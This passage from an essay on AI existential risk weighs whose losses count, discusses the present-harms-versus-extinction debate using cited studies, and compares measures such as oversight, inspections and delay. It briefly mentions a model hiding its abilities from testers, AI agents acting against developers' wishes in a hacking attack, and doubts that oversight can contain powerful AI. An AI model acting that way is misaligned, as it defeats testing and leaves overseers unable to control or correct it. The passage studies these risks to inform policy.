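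For people alive now, the project is an opportunity worth an average of 28 years of life each. This figure doesn't account for the view that being killed is worse than losing the same number of years to old age, or the view that people have a right to refuse the gamble.

The observer in the last column cares above all about preventing suffering. She also calls the project a threat, but she fears the outcome with conscious successors. Their civilisation would be so large that it would contain more suffering than ours, even though most of its members would be happy. By her values, the best of the four outcomes would be the one in which everyone dies and the AI feels nothing. On the observer-relative account, this verdict is relative to her values. If she believes everybody ought to share her priority, she is making an impersonal claim about what is bad.

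### Whose losses public bodies count

Governments also have to choose whom to count. Suppose a regulation would lower the chance of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points. A government that counted everybody alive would expect it to save 80,000 lives, while a British government that counted only the country's roughly 69 million residents would expect about 700. Counting future generations as well would bring the benefit to 80 billion years of life. A minister could reject the regulation on the second calculation and consider it clearly worthwhile on the third, without disputing any of the science.

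Official statements often avoid choosing between the accounts by including everyone. In November 2023 Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, spoke of "threats to humanity as a whole" and also of dangers to individuals, institutions and vulnerable groups. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, notes her careful wording. In 2022 a White House document had used "safety" to cover discrimination and bias, as Wang (2024) explains in *Contesting AI Safety*. Both statements are reasonable, but an official with one budget could not use either to decide how to divide it.

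In 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson published an editorial titled "AI safety on whose terms?" The question matters even if AI threatens everyone with extinction, because someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable and who will bear the burden of reducing it. A long pause in AI development might deprive a dying patient of her only chance of a cure, and a strict system for enforcing the pause might give one government a great deal of power over others.

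In November 2023 Lazar helped organise a meeting at Stanford about these disagreements. According to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), it brought AI safety researchers together with people who study fairness, accountability and transparency. A summary from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society says much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups, which may know a lot that developers don't. For example, a tenants' group might discover that software is wrongly rejecting applicants long before the company that sells it does. The group is less able to help determine whether a model is hiding its abilities from testers, but its members still have a stake in how dangerous that model may be to them.

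### Present harms and future harms

*Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public discusses risk, quotes the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics who agree with the editors usually have in mind harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy.

Whether someone worries about present harms or extinction doesn't show whether they hold the interest account or the impersonal one, because the timing of a harm doesn't settle whether its victims already exist. An AI disaster in 2030 would kill people who are alive now. A 1% chance of killing everybody amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which would be an urgent problem even if future generations didn't count. A biased system can also harm people who aren't born yet, if its developers leave it in use for decades.

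Some of the dispute is about evidence. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Few of the papers covered matters such as infrastructure or the power of large technology companies. Bareis and his colleagues want less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how AI is built into society. But they collected the papers in September 2024, and claims that AI could act against its developers' wishes have become less speculative since then because of incidents such as the hacking attack by AI agents that Suleyman describes.

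Another part of the dispute is about attention. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate debates about regulation, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to future AI.
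2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harms AI causes today.
3. So it does distract them.

There are good reasons to doubt both premises of the argument that fear of future AI risks distracts from present problems. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. Even if the fear did attract investment, some of the money could go towards fixing present problems. Distraction is still possible, since a parliament that spends a month on one AI bill has a month less for others.

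*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on how news headlines about AI affect public opinion, conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in all. Participants read five headlines about existential risks, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

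In the first experiment, headlines about existential risks raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and of its ability to cause present harms by 0.18. One result in the second experiment did suggest that existential risks distract from present harms, because people who read about existential risks rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. In that experiment, people in every group thought AI more likely to cause present harms than an existential catastrophe.

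This is good evidence that a few headlines don't stop people caring about bias or lost jobs. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show whether fear of extinction changes what regulators and funders pay attention to. Voters can worry about both kinds of problem at once, but any inspector a regulator assigns to one is unavailable for the other.

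### Measures that more than one account supports

Some measures are worth taking on several accounts of threat. In the invented project, suppose engineers could halve the probability of one or both of the deadly outcomes, and that little would change in the cases where those outcomes were averted. Alternatively, the government could cancel the project. The table shows how each choice would change the averages.

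| Measure | Total well-being | Years for each living person | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of replacement by AI that feels nothing | +5 | +2 | +1 |
| Halve the chance of replacement by conscious AI | −2.5 | +2 | −4 |
| Halve both chances | +2.5 | +4 | −3 |
| Cancel the project | +5 | −28 | −3 |

Halving both chances is the only option that is an improvement in every column. A reliable way to detect a dangerous AI and switch it off might halve both, because it would work whether or not the AI was conscious. A programme to ensure that any AI able to replace us would be happy might appeal to someone who accepts the total view, but it would do nothing for the people who were replaced. Cancelling the project appeals only to people who don't mind giving up the extra 28 years.

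The choice of measure also depends on forecasts. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) describes four ways humanity might survive. AI might never become powerful enough to destroy us, people might ban the research, powerful AI might have goals that leave us alone, or people might reliably detect and disable any AI that wanted to destroy us. Someone who puts her hopes in a ban should prepare to use an early accident to win support for one, while someone who puts hers in AI's goals should look for ways to cooperate with it. They could disagree about what to do even if they counted the same losses. Cappelen and his colleagues also doubt that oversight can be reliable enough to contain extremely powerful AI, so oversight may not be sufficient, even though it is the measure with the widest support.

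*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (2025) finds much overlap between groups that disagree about priorities. Independent inspections are a plausible example. An inspector who can see how a company trains and uses a model may find that the model treats some applicants unfairly, and also that nobody is checking what it does with its access to the company's computers. The inspector would need different tests for the two problems, but could use the same legal right of entry for both.

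Better medicine could also bring the delays recommended by the two accounts closer together. Bostrom points out that if people could expect to live much longer without superintelligence, they would have more time to wait for it to become safe. Suppose ordinary medical research cut the death rate by 90%, raising people's expected remaining life from 40 years to 400. With a starting risk of 50%, safety progress of 5% a year and no discounting, the best delay for people alive today would rise from 8.8 years to about 53. This is close to the 64 years that was best for all future generations when other dangers had a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year.
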